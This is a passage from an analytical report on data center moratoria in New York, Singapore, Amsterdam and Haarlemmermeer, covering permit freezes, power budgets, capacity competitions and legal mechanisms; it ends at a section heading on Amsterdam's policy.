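Hochul was still governor when data centers became a subject of statewide dispute. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025 alone. The state uses a little over 30 gigawatts at its summer peak. Many of the requests are probably speculative, but even a third of them would be a large addition.

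On July 14, 2026, Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centers. Maine's legislature had already passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes Hochul as saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill". Her main justification had shifted from climate targets in 2022 to electricity costs, although the order also covers water, air quality and noise.

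#### What counts as a data center

The order covers any data center that uses, or could use, 50 MW or more, according to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*. Buildings on the same site or on adjoining sites count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by building two 30 MW halls side by side. Two such halls a few miles apart would apparently each fall below it.

A site just under the limit can still do a lot of computing. A 49 MW data center with Google's average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 would have about 45 MW for its computers, enough for about 1,500 racks of AI chips at 30 kW each.

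The definition covers facilities that provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery, for customers or for the owner's own use. A site that trains AI models fits reasonably well, and the order lists AI as one of the causes of the growth in demand. A cryptocurrency mine fits less clearly. It processes data, but it stores very little, serves no customers, and usually lacks the backup power supplies that the definition lists as typical.

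The order exempts facilities of any size that are used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The research exemption explicitly includes quantum computing and biomedical work, and the education exemption explicitly includes Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing for academic AI research. The order therefore does not restrict AI computing as such. A university could in principle train a model on a 60 MW machine while a company with an identical machine waited for permits.

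#### Which permits are on hold

The environmental department must put aside any application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a covered data center, unless it declared the application complete before July 14. A permit is discretionary if officials have to weigh the evidence and may refuse the permit or attach conditions. An application is complete once the department has everything it needs to begin a full review. Developers whose applications met the deadline can still expect a decision, though not necessarily approval.

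The order also lets the department ask applicants to state in writing whether their project involves a data center. Otherwise, a developer might obtain a wetlands permit for an unspecified commercial building and reveal later that it was a data center.

The 2026 order is much broader than the 2022 law. It covers air, water, wetlands and some stormwater permits, no matter where the site gets its electricity. Unlike the 2022 law, it also applies to applications that had already been filed.

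The 2026 order falls well short of a ban on construction. The Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reported that no large data center could be built in the state for up to a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out that a project needing only local approvals may go ahead, because the order expressly leaves local permits alone. A company that moved into an existing industrial building, bought its power from the grid and used no large generators might need no discretionary approval from the state's environmental department. The state's more than 130 existing data centers can also keep operating, and can presumably swap in faster chips if the work requires no state permit.

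#### How long it lasts

A press release from Hochul's office, reprinted in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of "up to one year", but the order itself has no such limit. The hold continues until the Department of Public Service, which regulates utilities, submits a final GEIS on data centers, and the order sets no deadline for that. Foley's client note *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) also treats the year as the governor's description of how long the study should take.

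Several other parts of the order do have deadlines. The state's economic development agency had 60 days to publish guidance to help towns negotiate with developers for payments, local hiring and infrastructure. Utility regulators had the same 60 days to form a working group on grid connections. By February 12, 2027, they must publish a white paper with a full proposal for connecting large users.

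Regulators must also consider a Grid Acceleration Fund, which data centers might have to pay into before they connect. It would address the risk that a utility builds a substation for a 300 MW customer that later cancels, leaving households to pay for equipment nobody uses. If the developer has paid in advance, or into a shared insurance pool, the industry bears the loss. Rider A, the electricity tariff that ended Plattsburgh's main dispute with its miners, used prepayments and deposits for the same purpose.

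### Massena's 635 MW project

North Country Colocation Services runs a very large Bitcoin mine in a former aluminum plant in Massena, on the St. Lawrence River. The mine uses grid power, so the 2022 law never applied to it. Earlier in 2026, the company announced that it wanted to build a 635 MW data center. That is almost 13 times the order's threshold and about 70% of the output of the Moses-Saunders dam, according to New York Almanack.

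Massena's town board voted 3–2 in September to reject a six-month local moratorium, over the objections of a group from the nearby Mohawk community of Akwesasne. The town already has three major industrial cleanup sites, mostly from aluminum production. The vote did not affect the state's hold.

The company could not have met the July 14 cutoff for any permit that requires an environmental review. New York's rules generally treat such an application as incomplete until the agency leading the review finds that the project will have no significant impact or accepts a draft impact statement. In late November, a consultant for the town's planning board had only just identified engineering firms to help with the reviews, according to North Country Now's *Massena Planning Board facing further scrutiny after engineering firms identified*.

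The hold's effect depends on which state permits the project needs. Backing up the entire site would require more than 250 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, and certainly an air permit. The company could avoid this by accepting power interruptions, as cryptocurrency miners do. A stormwater permit would be harder to avoid, because a 1.5-million-square-foot building could cover as much as 34 acres. Davis Wright Tremaine lists certain stormwater permits among those the order may affect.

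Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) interprets the order as temporarily barring environmental reviews of individual data centers, but Massena's planning board has gone ahead with its own. North Country Now's *Packed house at Massena Town Board* reported that the Mohawk community again called for a local moratorium in November. The town scheduled a hearing for December 3 on a proposed law to regulate data centers. North Country Now's *Data center proposal finds moderate support* describes more than two and a half hours of public comment at a special meeting, with a friendlier tone than before.

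If Massena's review takes until the summer of 2027 and the state lifts its hold on time, the freeze will have delayed the company very little. The developer of a large project has many months of local work to do before it needs state permits, and the order does not prevent it from doing that work now. The freeze causes a longer delay for a developer who had finished the local steps by July 2026 and was one document short of a complete state application.

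The order has also affected projects that face local opposition. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported that the order would affect TeraWulf's planned data center in Lansing. If the town adopts its proposed zoning ban, the project will remain blocked after the state freeze ends.

### The legislature's broader bill

When Hochul issued the order, she already had a stricter bill she could sign. On June 4, 2026, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642/A11560), which would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

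An earlier Senate bill, S9144, would have gone much further than the order, stopping state and local permits of every kind for at least three years. DLA Piper's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits* notes that it would have applied even to data centers under construction if they still needed a permit to open. The bill would have closed the two largest gaps in the order, local approvals and half-built projects. It would also have left some owners with finished buildings they could not use, making a legal challenge very likely.

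| | 2022 mining law | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits frozen | Air permits for fossil-fuel plants supplying mines behind the meter | Discretionary state environmental permits | State permits for new large data centers |
| Size threshold | None | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Length | Two years | Until the final GEIS | One year |
| Agency responsible for the study | Environmental Conservation | Public Service | Environmental Conservation |
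| Status in early December 2026 | Expired in November 2024 | In force | Passed; neither signed nor vetoed |

Most of the act consists of permanent rules that would apply after the one-year moratorium ended. Large data centers would pay for electricity and water under separate new rate classes, and the state would have to hold a public hearing before approving any future permit. The data centers would also have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026).

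Some of these rules would also apply to existing data centers. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports that new and existing data centers would have to meet energy-efficiency goals. Existing sites that add 20 MW or more would have to pay for benefits to their host communities, such as home energy upgrades. Builders would have to pay prevailing wages and use American iron and steel. For an established operator, these obligations could easily cost more than a one-year delay to an expansion.

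One of Hochul's staff called the legislation complicated and said an executive order was the fastest way to act while the governor negotiated with lawmakers. The order took effect at once, but it more than doubled the size a project could reach before the pause applied and omitted the act's renewable energy and labor requirements. Lawyers quoted by Foley compared it to Hochul's 2024 use of executive action to change Manhattan's congestion pricing policy, which the legislature had approved.

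Steve Hughes (2026) reported in Newsday's *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that in early September the bill was still awaiting a decision, one of more than 750 the legislature had passed. Such waits are normal in New York, where governors call up bills in batches through the end of the year. In November Hochul finished a batch of 61, signing 40 and vetoing 21. According to Dalban's December report, cited at the beginning, the data center bill was still on its way to her, so she had neither signed nor vetoed it.

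Hochul could still compromise. She sometimes signs a bill in return for a promise from lawmakers to amend it the following year, as she did with at least five of the November bills (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). Such a deal could raise the threshold to 50 MW or drop the rules for existing sites. If she signed the act as it stands, projects between 20 and 50 MW would face a pause for the first time.

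### What happens if the second study is late

The data center study has started much faster than the mining study. Regulators published its draft scope about two months after the order, whereas the environmental department was still collecting comments on the mining study's draft scope more than fourteen months after the mining law took effect.

| Step | Mining study | Data center study |
|---|---|---|
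| Freeze begins | November 22, 2022 | July 14, 2026 |
| Draft scope | Comments due February 9, 2024 | September 17, 2026 |
| Final scope | April 10, 2024 | Not yet published in mid-November 2026 |
| Draft study | May 2025 | Still to come |
| Target for the final study | November 22, 2023, by law | July 2027, by the governor's estimate |
| End of the freeze | November 22, 2024, by law | Submission of the final study |

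Even so, July 2027 looks optimistic. Comments on the draft scope closed in early November 2026, which left a little over eight months to settle the scope, write the draft, take comments on it and produce a final version. For the mining study, the environmental department took about thirteen months to get from the final scope to a draft. If the data center study took as long, and regulators settled its scope in January 2027, the draft would appear around February 2028.

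Most of the people asking for a slower process support the moratorium. In October, Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for five public hearings and for 120 days of comment on the scope instead of 30. Kelles, who had introduced the mining bill that became law in 2022, argued in the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026) that the state might never examine questions left out of the final scope. Regulators extended the comment period by only two weeks, to the day after the November election, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026).

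A longer study prolongs the freeze under the order, whereas under the 2022 law it only used up more of the freeze. Krueger and Kelles gave good reasons for wanting more time, but the order also gives anyone who wants fewer data centers a reason to ask for a longer study, and gives developers a reason to want a short, narrow one.

The scope of the study is also disputed. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a local news report, says the draft scope includes water, wildlife, farmland, noise, public health and the state's climate targets. But Earthjustice and 23 other groups called it too narrow. According to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), they objected that regulators would mainly examine the effects of new rules for connecting data centers to the grid, and might neglect the effects of the data centers themselves.

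These two accounts are compatible, because a study can list noise as a subject and still say little about it. That is more likely with utility regulators in charge, since they know about grids and prices, while the environmental department, which has the expertise on air and water, has only a supporting role under the order. The act would have put the environmental department in charge, but that department took two and a half years to produce a draft on mining.

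Speakers at the study's technical conference on October 28 assumed that fossil fuels would supply the new data centers until 2035 or 2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). This added to Earthjustice's concerns, and in November the group asked regulators to hold a second conference on renewable power.

If there is no final study by July 14, 2027, nothing in the order will release the applications. Hochul or a future governor could end the hold by amending or revoking the order. Otherwise, developers would have to keep waiting or go to court. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unsettled whether a governor can suspend permit processing by executive action, and developers would have a stronger complaint if the hold had outlasted its announced length.

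This makes the 2026 freeze harder to wait out than the 2022 one, but easier for one person to end. The mining law bound the governor for two years, whereas the order lasts only while she supports it. Its length also depends on a study by officials in her own administration, who can shorten the freeze by finishing quickly.

If the study arrives on time, the pause could end before new rules are in place. The governor's office promised that the pause would end once the state had finalized its new standards, but the order requires only a final report. Regulators would still have to turn the February white paper into binding rules, and Hochul plans to seek legislation in 2027 on tax breaks for large data centers and on who pays for grid upgrades. The environmental department could therefore resume processing applications before developers, or the households sharing the grid with them, know who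 will pay for the new lines.

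## Withholding land and capacity: Singapore's pause from 2019 to 2022

Singapore stopped new data centers in 2019. Officials told the industry that there would be a "temporary pause" in growth, but they did not publish a start date or a definition of the projects covered, whereas New York published both at the start of each of its freezes. Singapore apparently needed no new law, because a developer there usually has to lease its site from the state.

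### What the pause covered

The fullest official description of the pause is the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). Louis Chua, an opposition member, had asked in a parliamentary question whether there was a moratorium, what its terms were and when the government had announced it. The minister, Chan Chun Sing, replied that the government had stopped releasing state land for data centers and had also stopped their development on "existing State land", which presumably means sites that companies had already leased. He gave no start date more exact than 2019, when the government "informed the industry".

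Chan's reason was the speed of growth. In the previous five years, the government had approved 14 data centers on industrial state land, with a total IT capacity (the power available to the computers themselves) of 768 MW. In the five years before that, it had approved 12, with 307 MW. The number approved had barely changed, but their average capacity had risen from about 26 MW to 55 MW, so a limit on the number of sites would not have prevented most of the growth.

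Companies could still build facilities that the government had approved before the pause, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. This exemption may have been large, because many of the 14 approved data centers were probably unfinished in 2019. Existing data centers stayed open, and Chan mentioned no limit on the equipment inside them.

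### The state as landlord

Singapore's planning rules treat a data center as an industrial use, and the state owns most industrial land. A government agency called JTC leases this land to companies for fixed terms. JTC could decline to offer a site to a company that had none. It could also block construction by existing tenants, since its *Plan consent for qualified person submission* requires them to obtain consent for new buildings, extensions and alterations. Without this second power, a data center company could have taken over the lease of a warehouse and converted the building.

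Chan did not say how the pause applied to privately owned land. A developer with a private site would still have needed planning permission and a large power supply, so the government had other ways to block a project there.

The Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts foreign investment to Singapore, made the pause harder to work around. It consulted the industry during the pause and later helped choose which companies could build, whereas in many countries an investment agency would have sided with developers against the planners. EDB also ran grants and tax allowances that data center operators could apply for, which gave them another reason to stay on good terms with it.

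The government seems to have relied on these general powers alone. Drew Network Asia's *Public consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) described the government's 2026 draft law on data centers as Singapore's first dedicated regulatory framework for digital infrastructure services. In CNA's *Dennis Tan on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), a member of Parliament called the bill the first Singapore law specifically about how data centers use electricity and water.

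### Electricity, carbon and land

Singapore's data centers used 2.75 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, or 5.3% of the country's total, according to *MCI response to PQ on data on total carbon emissions* (2021), from what is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). In 2020 they used 3.40 terawatt-hours, or about 7%, but this percentage is less certain because the national statistics the ministry cited for that year covered only January to July.

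The data centers' 3.40 terawatt-hours a year is an average of about 390 MW, including cooling. Singapore had about 1,000 MW of IT capacity in 2021, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). Customers often lease more capacity than they use, and some of the halls were probably new and still filling up. Electricity use could therefore have more than doubled without any new approvals. The pause did little about consumption in 2019, but it kept the government from committing to much more. If the 768 MW approved in the previous five years ran at full power, the computers alone would use about 6.7 terawatt-hours a year, or 13% of the country's 2019 consumption.

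Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas and has little room for wind or solar farms, so more computing generally means more emissions. Ministers repeatedly cited the country's commitments under the Paris Agreement. Puthucheary (2024) gave these as peak emissions by 2030 and net zero by 2050 in *Opening Remarks by SMS Janil Puthucheary at ATxSummit Digital Sustainability Forum*. He said that data centers produced 82% of the information and communications sector's emissions, and still put their share of national electricity use at 7%. The second figure is a better measure of the problem, because the rest of the sector is largely offices and telephone networks, which emit little.

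Land was a weaker reason for the pause. Chan's answer mentions only water and electricity, though EDB added land to the list in 2022. *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* (Caillavet, 2025) reports that the government has since set aside 20 hectares on Jurong Island, an industrial island, for up to 700 MW of data centers. At that density, all of Singapore's current data center capacity would fit on about 46 hectares, less than 0.1% of the country. Older data centers use more land per megawatt, and suitable sites may be scarce. Still, these figures suggest that electricity and emissions limited data centers more than land did, and that the government withheld land mainly because that was something it controlled.

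### Singapore's position as a regional hub

The industry mainly objected that customers would go elsewhere. Wong Wai Meng, chairman of the trade association SGTech, said Singapore had forfeited investment that could have added 200 MW, according to iTNews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. That estimate is fairly modest, equal to about 16 months of approvals at the earlier pace. Less than 2% of data center space was vacant, and prices had risen since 2020. Developers were already announcing projects across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam.

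Chan replied that Singapore wanted "quality, not quantity". On this view, a hub needs the data centers that connect networks and serve banks, cloud customers and regional headquarters, while other computing can be located elsewhere. The government later applied this idea by asking companies that wanted to build data centers how they would strengthen Singapore's position as a hub. In 2024 a spokesperson for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the sector, argued that Singapore remained attractive because of its wider role as a business and digital center, according to The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024).

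Ministers also denied that they wanted less computing. When a member asked in parliament whether the government was pushing for more data centers, Puthucheary said that it was, but that it had set no target for Singapore's share of the world's computing (Leader of the Opposition, *Specific Targets for Singapore's Global Share of Aggregate Computing Power*, 2024).

The early evidence mostly supports the government. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield ranked Singapore first among Asia-Pacific data center markets in 2022, after the pause. In DatacenterDynamics' *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers*, Jabez Tan of Structure Research predicted that Singapore would always be a hub, though the region would depend on it less. But a hub can keep its rank while most new construction happens elsewhere, and proximity to customers matters less for AI training than for a bank's servers.

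Two members of Parliament raised the worry again in October 2026, asking whether stricter rules would drive investment to regional rivals. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the minister, Tan Kiat How, answered that clear rules gave businesses certainty. He also had a new argument, because some of those rivals now had the same problem, including Thailand, which had frozen approvals for new data centers earlier that year.

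### From a pause to a competition

The pause ended informally, as it had begun. On January 11, 2022, the new trade minister, Gan Kim Yong, answered another question from Chua by saying that the review was finished and that Singapore would be "more selective". He did not say the pause was over. DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions* reported that Singapore "appears to have lifted" it.

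Officials gave the industry more detail at a virtual meeting the same month, DatacenterDynamics reported. They would approve at most three data centers of 10 to 30 MW each, with a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or below, and would look favorably on companies that had already built and run data centers in Singapore. The trade press put the total at 60 MW a year. By July, officials had changed the terms so that a single company could propose up to 60 MW and winners would get 30-year leases instead of 20-year ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore to restart datacentre builds with sustainability focus*. Jabez Tan found the new limit "somewhat perplexing" because one winner could take the whole amount, though he noted that the government was willing to offer more for attractive proposals.

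EDB and IMDA opened this pilot competition on July 20, 2022, and gave companies four months to apply. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) lists what they wanted:

- a PUE of 1.3 or better with the computers at full load, efficient computing equipment and the top grade of Singapore's green-building certificate;
- plans to cut carbon emissions through renewable energy or newer sources such as hydrogen;
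- better international connections for Singapore;
- investment in the wider economy, such as research and product development.

The PUE requirement was strict by local standards. Computer Weekly cites a study that put Singapore's average at 1.9 in 2020. A data center at 1.3 can run about 46% more computers on the same electricity than one at 1.9. Measuring at full load makes a data center look more efficient, however, because cooling and power equipment usually wastes proportionally more electricity when a building is half empty.

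The agencies received more than 20 proposals, and in July 2023 they provisionally awarded about 80 MW to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Jabez Tan had expected the emphasis on connectivity to favor companies like Equinix over those that build for the largest cloud firms, but Microsoft, one of those cloud firms, won capacity of its own. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023) credits the winners as a group with liquid cooling, more submarine cable capacity, AI computing and "significant economic commitments". It does not list each company's commitments or explain why the other proposals were rejected.

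The new buildings took years to arrive. DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, broke ground on its 20 MW site in July 2025. Equinix expected to open its own 20 MW building in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Equinix to Build 6th Data Centre in Singapore With 348M Investment* (2024). That opening would come about eight years after the pause began.

### The roadmap and the second competition

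In May 2024 IMDA published the Green Data Centre Roadmap, which promised at least 300 MW of additional capacity in the near term and offered another 200 MW or more to data centers that used green energy. Puthucheary said that if this extra capacity really was green, the government would have no reason to stop at 200 MW. The roadmap also offered grants for efficient equipment and aimed to reduce large data centers' water use from a median of 2.2 cubic meters per megawatt-hour to 2.0 or less.

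The second competition began in December 2025. EDB published the terms in *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) and the results in *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026).

| | Pilot competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Capacity on offer | About 60 MW, according to the trade press | At least 200 MW |
| Highest PUE allowed at full load | 1.3 | 1.25 |
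| Green energy | Plans, with no minimum share | At least 50% from eligible sources |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Awarded | About 80 MW, July 2023 | 200 MW, August 2026 |
| Winners | AirTrunk–ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia (50 MW each) |

With the stricter PUE, the same electricity supports only about 4% more computing. The green energy rule is much harder to meet. Eligible sources include biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, fuel cells that capture their carbon, and solar panels on the building itself. Solar panels in Singapore average perhaps 30 watts per square meter over a full day and night. Supplying half of a 50 MW site would take more than 80 hectares of panels, four times the area set aside on Jurong Island, where all four winners must build. The winners will therefore depend mostly on the fuels. In 2022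 Chris Street of the property firm JLL told DatacenterDynamics that hydrogen was not yet available on the scale a data center needs, so the winners may not be able to keep their promises.

The competitions ended the pause without restoring the old rate of growth. They awarded about 280 MW in the roughly seven years after 2019, or about 40 MW a year, compared with more than 150 MW a year approved by the government before the pause. The actual rate since 2019 may be somewhat higher, because companies with "uniquely differentiated value propositions" can win capacity through a separate EDB scheme. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in March that there is no ceiling on total capacity, but the agencies will not review the need for another competition until 2028.

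A government can avoid a rush of projects at the end of a moratorium by holding a competition for new capacity. When New York's hold on permits ends, every waiting developer can proceed at once, whereas Singapore decides in advance how many megawatts to release. Singapore's competition also brought in submarine cables, research and a market for cleaner fuels, while an auction would have raised money. However, officials have to compare very different promises, and outsiders cannot easily check their judgment. In the second competition, the government also asked companies to strengthen Singapore as a hub for AI, so by then it was using its control over land to attract AI computing.

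### Why nobody seems to have sued

No company appears to have challenged the pause in court, for several likely reasons. A company that JTC refused a lease had lost no property and had no right to the land. The companies with the most to lose already had approvals, and the pause exempted them. A tenant that wanted to build on its existing site had more reason to complain, but it still needed its landlord's consent. The government had also published no order for a court to strike down, and any company that sued would later have had to ask the same government for capacity.

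Because the government published no order, a developer deciding whether to wait or build in Johor also could not look up when the pause would end or what would satisfy the government. Chan said in February 2021 that the government would share its plans later that year, but Gan did not announce the end of the review until January 2022. After the first competition, EDB said it aimed to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but the next awards took 37 months. Sources disagree even about how long the pause lasted. Computer Weekly calls it a two-year moratorium, Caillavet a four-year one, and MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024) a "three-year pause".

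In January 2025 He Ting Ru, an opposition member of Parliament, asked what share of Singapore's electricity data centers would use after the planned expansion. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025) gives no percentage and says only that the growth was consistent with emissions peaking in 2028.

The Digital Infrastructure Bill, which Parliament passed on October 7, 2026, wrote part of the system into law. A public consultation drew 25 responses, and 19 members later spoke in a five-hour debate. Any data center with at least 3 MW of computing equipment, including those already running, will need a license and will have to meet efficiency standards. The government can now enforce the promises companies make to win capacity by making them license conditions, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations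 For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). Lee reports fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore. Regulators have not yet set the efficiency standards, and EDB and IMDA still decide who may build.

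## Freezing building permits: Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer since 2019

Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, the neighboring municipality that contains Schiphol airport, had much less power over data centers in 2019 than Singapore's government, which could stop one by declining to lease it land. Dutch planning law obliged the two municipalities to grant most of the building permits that data center developers requested. In July 2019 they froze those permits for a year with a preparatory decision (*voorbereidingsbesluit*), which holds up new building applications while a council drafts a new plan. Haarlemmermeer then adopted binding zoning rules, but Amsterdam let its freeze lapse without any and adopted a zoning ban only in 2025.

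### Why the cities could not refuse data centers

Dutch zoning plans sort businesses into categories by the nuisance they cause. Data centers emit little noise or smell, so they usually fall into a low category that ordinary business zones allow. *Increasing control of data centre locations*, a guide to the new policies by the law firm Stibbe, explains that a municipality could not refuse a data center a building permit in such a zone if the design met the building regulations, however much electricity the building would use.

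The grid companies could not refuse data centers either. In 2019 the Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that the law obliged both Liander, which runs the local grid, and TenneT, which runs the national high-voltage grid, to supply them. Neither company had connection criteria like those that later produced Dublin's de facto moratorium.

Demand grew much faster than the grid. *How Data Centers Have Come to Matter* (Monstadt and Saltzman 2025, International Journal of Urban and Regional Research) draws on policy documents, press coverage and interviews with 16 people from government, utilities and the industry in the Amsterdam region. It reports that data centers' electricity demand in Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer rose by 65% between 2017 and 2019. The parent company of Liander, the grid operator, said that connecting one average data center usually exhausted a transformer station's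 spare capacity. A new substation takes five to seven years to plan and build. Liander had a reason not to build early, because the regulator penalizes grid operators for unused capacity, and one of its managers said the company basically waited for data centers to ask.

The region had faced the same problem in 1999, when projected demand from data centers reached 600 MW and the authorities announced a moratorium. Some investors went elsewhere. Then the dot-com crash bankrupted several data center companies, the shortage eased, and the moratorium never took effect.

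### How a preparatory decision works

A municipal council starts by declaring that it is preparing a new zoning plan for some or all of its territory. It can do this before writing any of the plan. *Het bestemmingsplan in 25 stappen*, a guide to Dutch zoning by the engineering consultancy Peutz, places this preparatory decision near the start of the process, before the research, the consultations and the draft.

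The freeze can therefore begin almost at once. Haarlemmermeer's council voted on July 11, 2019, and its decision took effect the next day, so applications filed after that were too late. New York, by contrast, gave the owners of gas-powered mines more than five months between the legislature's vote and the cutoff for applications.

While the freeze lasts, officials must hold any new building application it covers, neither granting nor refusing it. The council can also forbid changes in how owners use land and buildings, as Haarlemmermeer did, so a developer cannot turn an existing warehouse into a data center. Nobody can object to or appeal against the decision to impose the freeze.

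Applications filed before the freeze continued under the old rules. The Dutch Data Center Association told the industry in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (July 25, 2019) that the freeze did not affect ongoing or pending projects in Amsterdam. Operators could presumably also install faster machines in existing halls, since this needs no new building or change of use.

A municipal preparatory decision lapses after one year unless the council has published a draft zoning plan for comment by then. If the council misses that deadline, it must judge the waiting applications by the old zoning plan, which may require it to approve them. If it meets the deadline, the freeze can continue while it finishes the plan. The freeze also ends when the new rules take effect, as happened in Leiden on April 16, 2026, according to Gemeente Leiden's *Technische verwerking vervallen Voorbereidingsbesluit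 datacentra* (2026) (*gemeente* means municipality).

### The freeze of July 2019

Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer announced their freezes together on July 12, 2019. The aldermen responsible, Marieke van Doorninck and Mariëtte Sedee, said that data centers had become indispensable but took up a lot of space and put a heavy load on the electricity grid. Computer Weekly's *Dutch authorities temporarily halt datacentre construction* quotes them as saying that municipalities had "hardly any instruments" to control where data centers went or what requirements they met. At least 33 data centers stood within 20 kilometers of Amsterdam.

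Sources give different dates for the freeze. The official notice, Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), says that both councils voted on July 11. A minister's reply in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), a record of the Dutch lower house, puts Amsterdam's decision on July 12. The Dutch Data Center Association, a trade association, later gave the date as June 11 in *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* (2020), and Monstadt and Saltzman also place the announcement in June. The official documents and the association's own statement from July 2019 show that June is wrong.

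The date Amsterdam's freeze took legal effect is less clear. Stibbe says that it expired on July 31, 2020, so the one-year freeze may have begun almost three weeks after it was announced. If so, developers in Amsterdam would have had time to file permit applications before it began, unlike their competitors in Haarlemmermeer.

The Dutch Data Center Association was astonished by the freeze. In DatacenterDynamics' *Amsterdam pauses data center building*, a spokesperson called it "a very sudden decision" that did not fit Amsterdam's ambition to be Europe's digital city. The association argued that data centers took up hardly any space compared with other industries, that more than 80% of them ran on green electricity, and that together with cloud companies they attracted 20% of foreign direct investment in the Netherlands. These were reasonable points about the industry's value, but they did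 not address the cities' complaint about the grid, since transformers have to carry the same load whether the electricity comes from wind or coal.

The association's argument about location was better. The industry and the national government were already planning to direct growth gradually to places within 30 kilometers of Amsterdam, and the freeze interrupted that work. It also left neighboring municipalities such as Almere and Diemen open to new projects. Weesp, a small town that is now part of Amsterdam, took its own preparatory decision in March 2020 (Gemeente Weesp, 2020).

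The cities invited the association to help write the new policy, and it accepted. The cities had planned to finish by the end of 2019, but the drafts did not appear until the summer of 2020. By then the association was calling the talks constructive, and its director, Stijn Grove, said he was positive about the growth that both drafts allowed. The association subtitled its article on the drafts "another 10 years of sustainable growth".

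### Power budgets and permitted clusters

The new policies limited data centers to four areas in each municipality and gave them a budget of electrical capacity until 2030.

| | Amsterdam | Haarlemmermeer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for growth to 2030 | 670 MVA, at most 67 MVA a year | 550 MVA, not counting some sites with earlier permit applications |
| Permitted areas | Science Park, Amstel III, the port, parts of Schinkelkwartier | Polanenpark, Schiphol-Rijk, Schiphol Trade Park, Corneliahoeve |
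| Smallest data center covered | 5 MVA | No minimum |
| Legal force in 2020 | Policy without a zoning plan | Zoning plan |

Megavolt-amperes (MVA) measure the voltage of a connection multiplied by the current it carries. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current are often slightly out of step, so part of the current does no useful work. Multiplying the MVA by the power factor, which is at most 1, gives the useful power in megawatts. With a power factor of 0.95, Amsterdam's 670 MVA equals about 637 MW and Haarlemmermeer's 550 MVA about 523 MW. Grid engineers prefer MVA because cables and transformers have to carry all the current, useful or not.

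These budgets were generous. The revised policy from Gemeente Amsterdam (2026) shows that the maximum power the city's data centers had contracted to draw rose from 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024, about 6 MW a year. The 2020 policy allowed more than ten times that rate. The comparison is rough because the budget counted the technical capacity of connections, which can be larger than the contracted amount. Still, a limit that high would have restrained only growth far faster than in the past. Haarlemmermeer's final budget was smaller than the 750 MVA in its draft, though part of the difference may come from how the municipality counted projects that had already applied.

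Amsterdam also required new data centers to have a power usage effectiveness below 1.2, build upward instead of outward, and make their waste heat available to nearby buildings. In both municipalities, a data center above 80 MVA had to build its own 150-kilovolt substation. A Liander manager told Monstadt and Saltzman in a 2022 interview that a customer of that size takes up a whole transformer, and asked whether the public should pay for it.

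Haarlemmermeer wrote its budget into a zoning plan, so officials could refuse a building permit for a project that would exceed it. A new data center also had to obtain written advice from the grid operator and could not open without a large enough grid connection. This gave the municipality some of the control over electricity that it had lacked in 2019. The plan defined a data center as a company mainly concerned with storing and processing information on servers. Stibbe noticed a weakness in this definition, which fits the tenant who owns the servers better than the landlord who supplies the building, power and cooling.

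### Amsterdam's policy without a zoning plan

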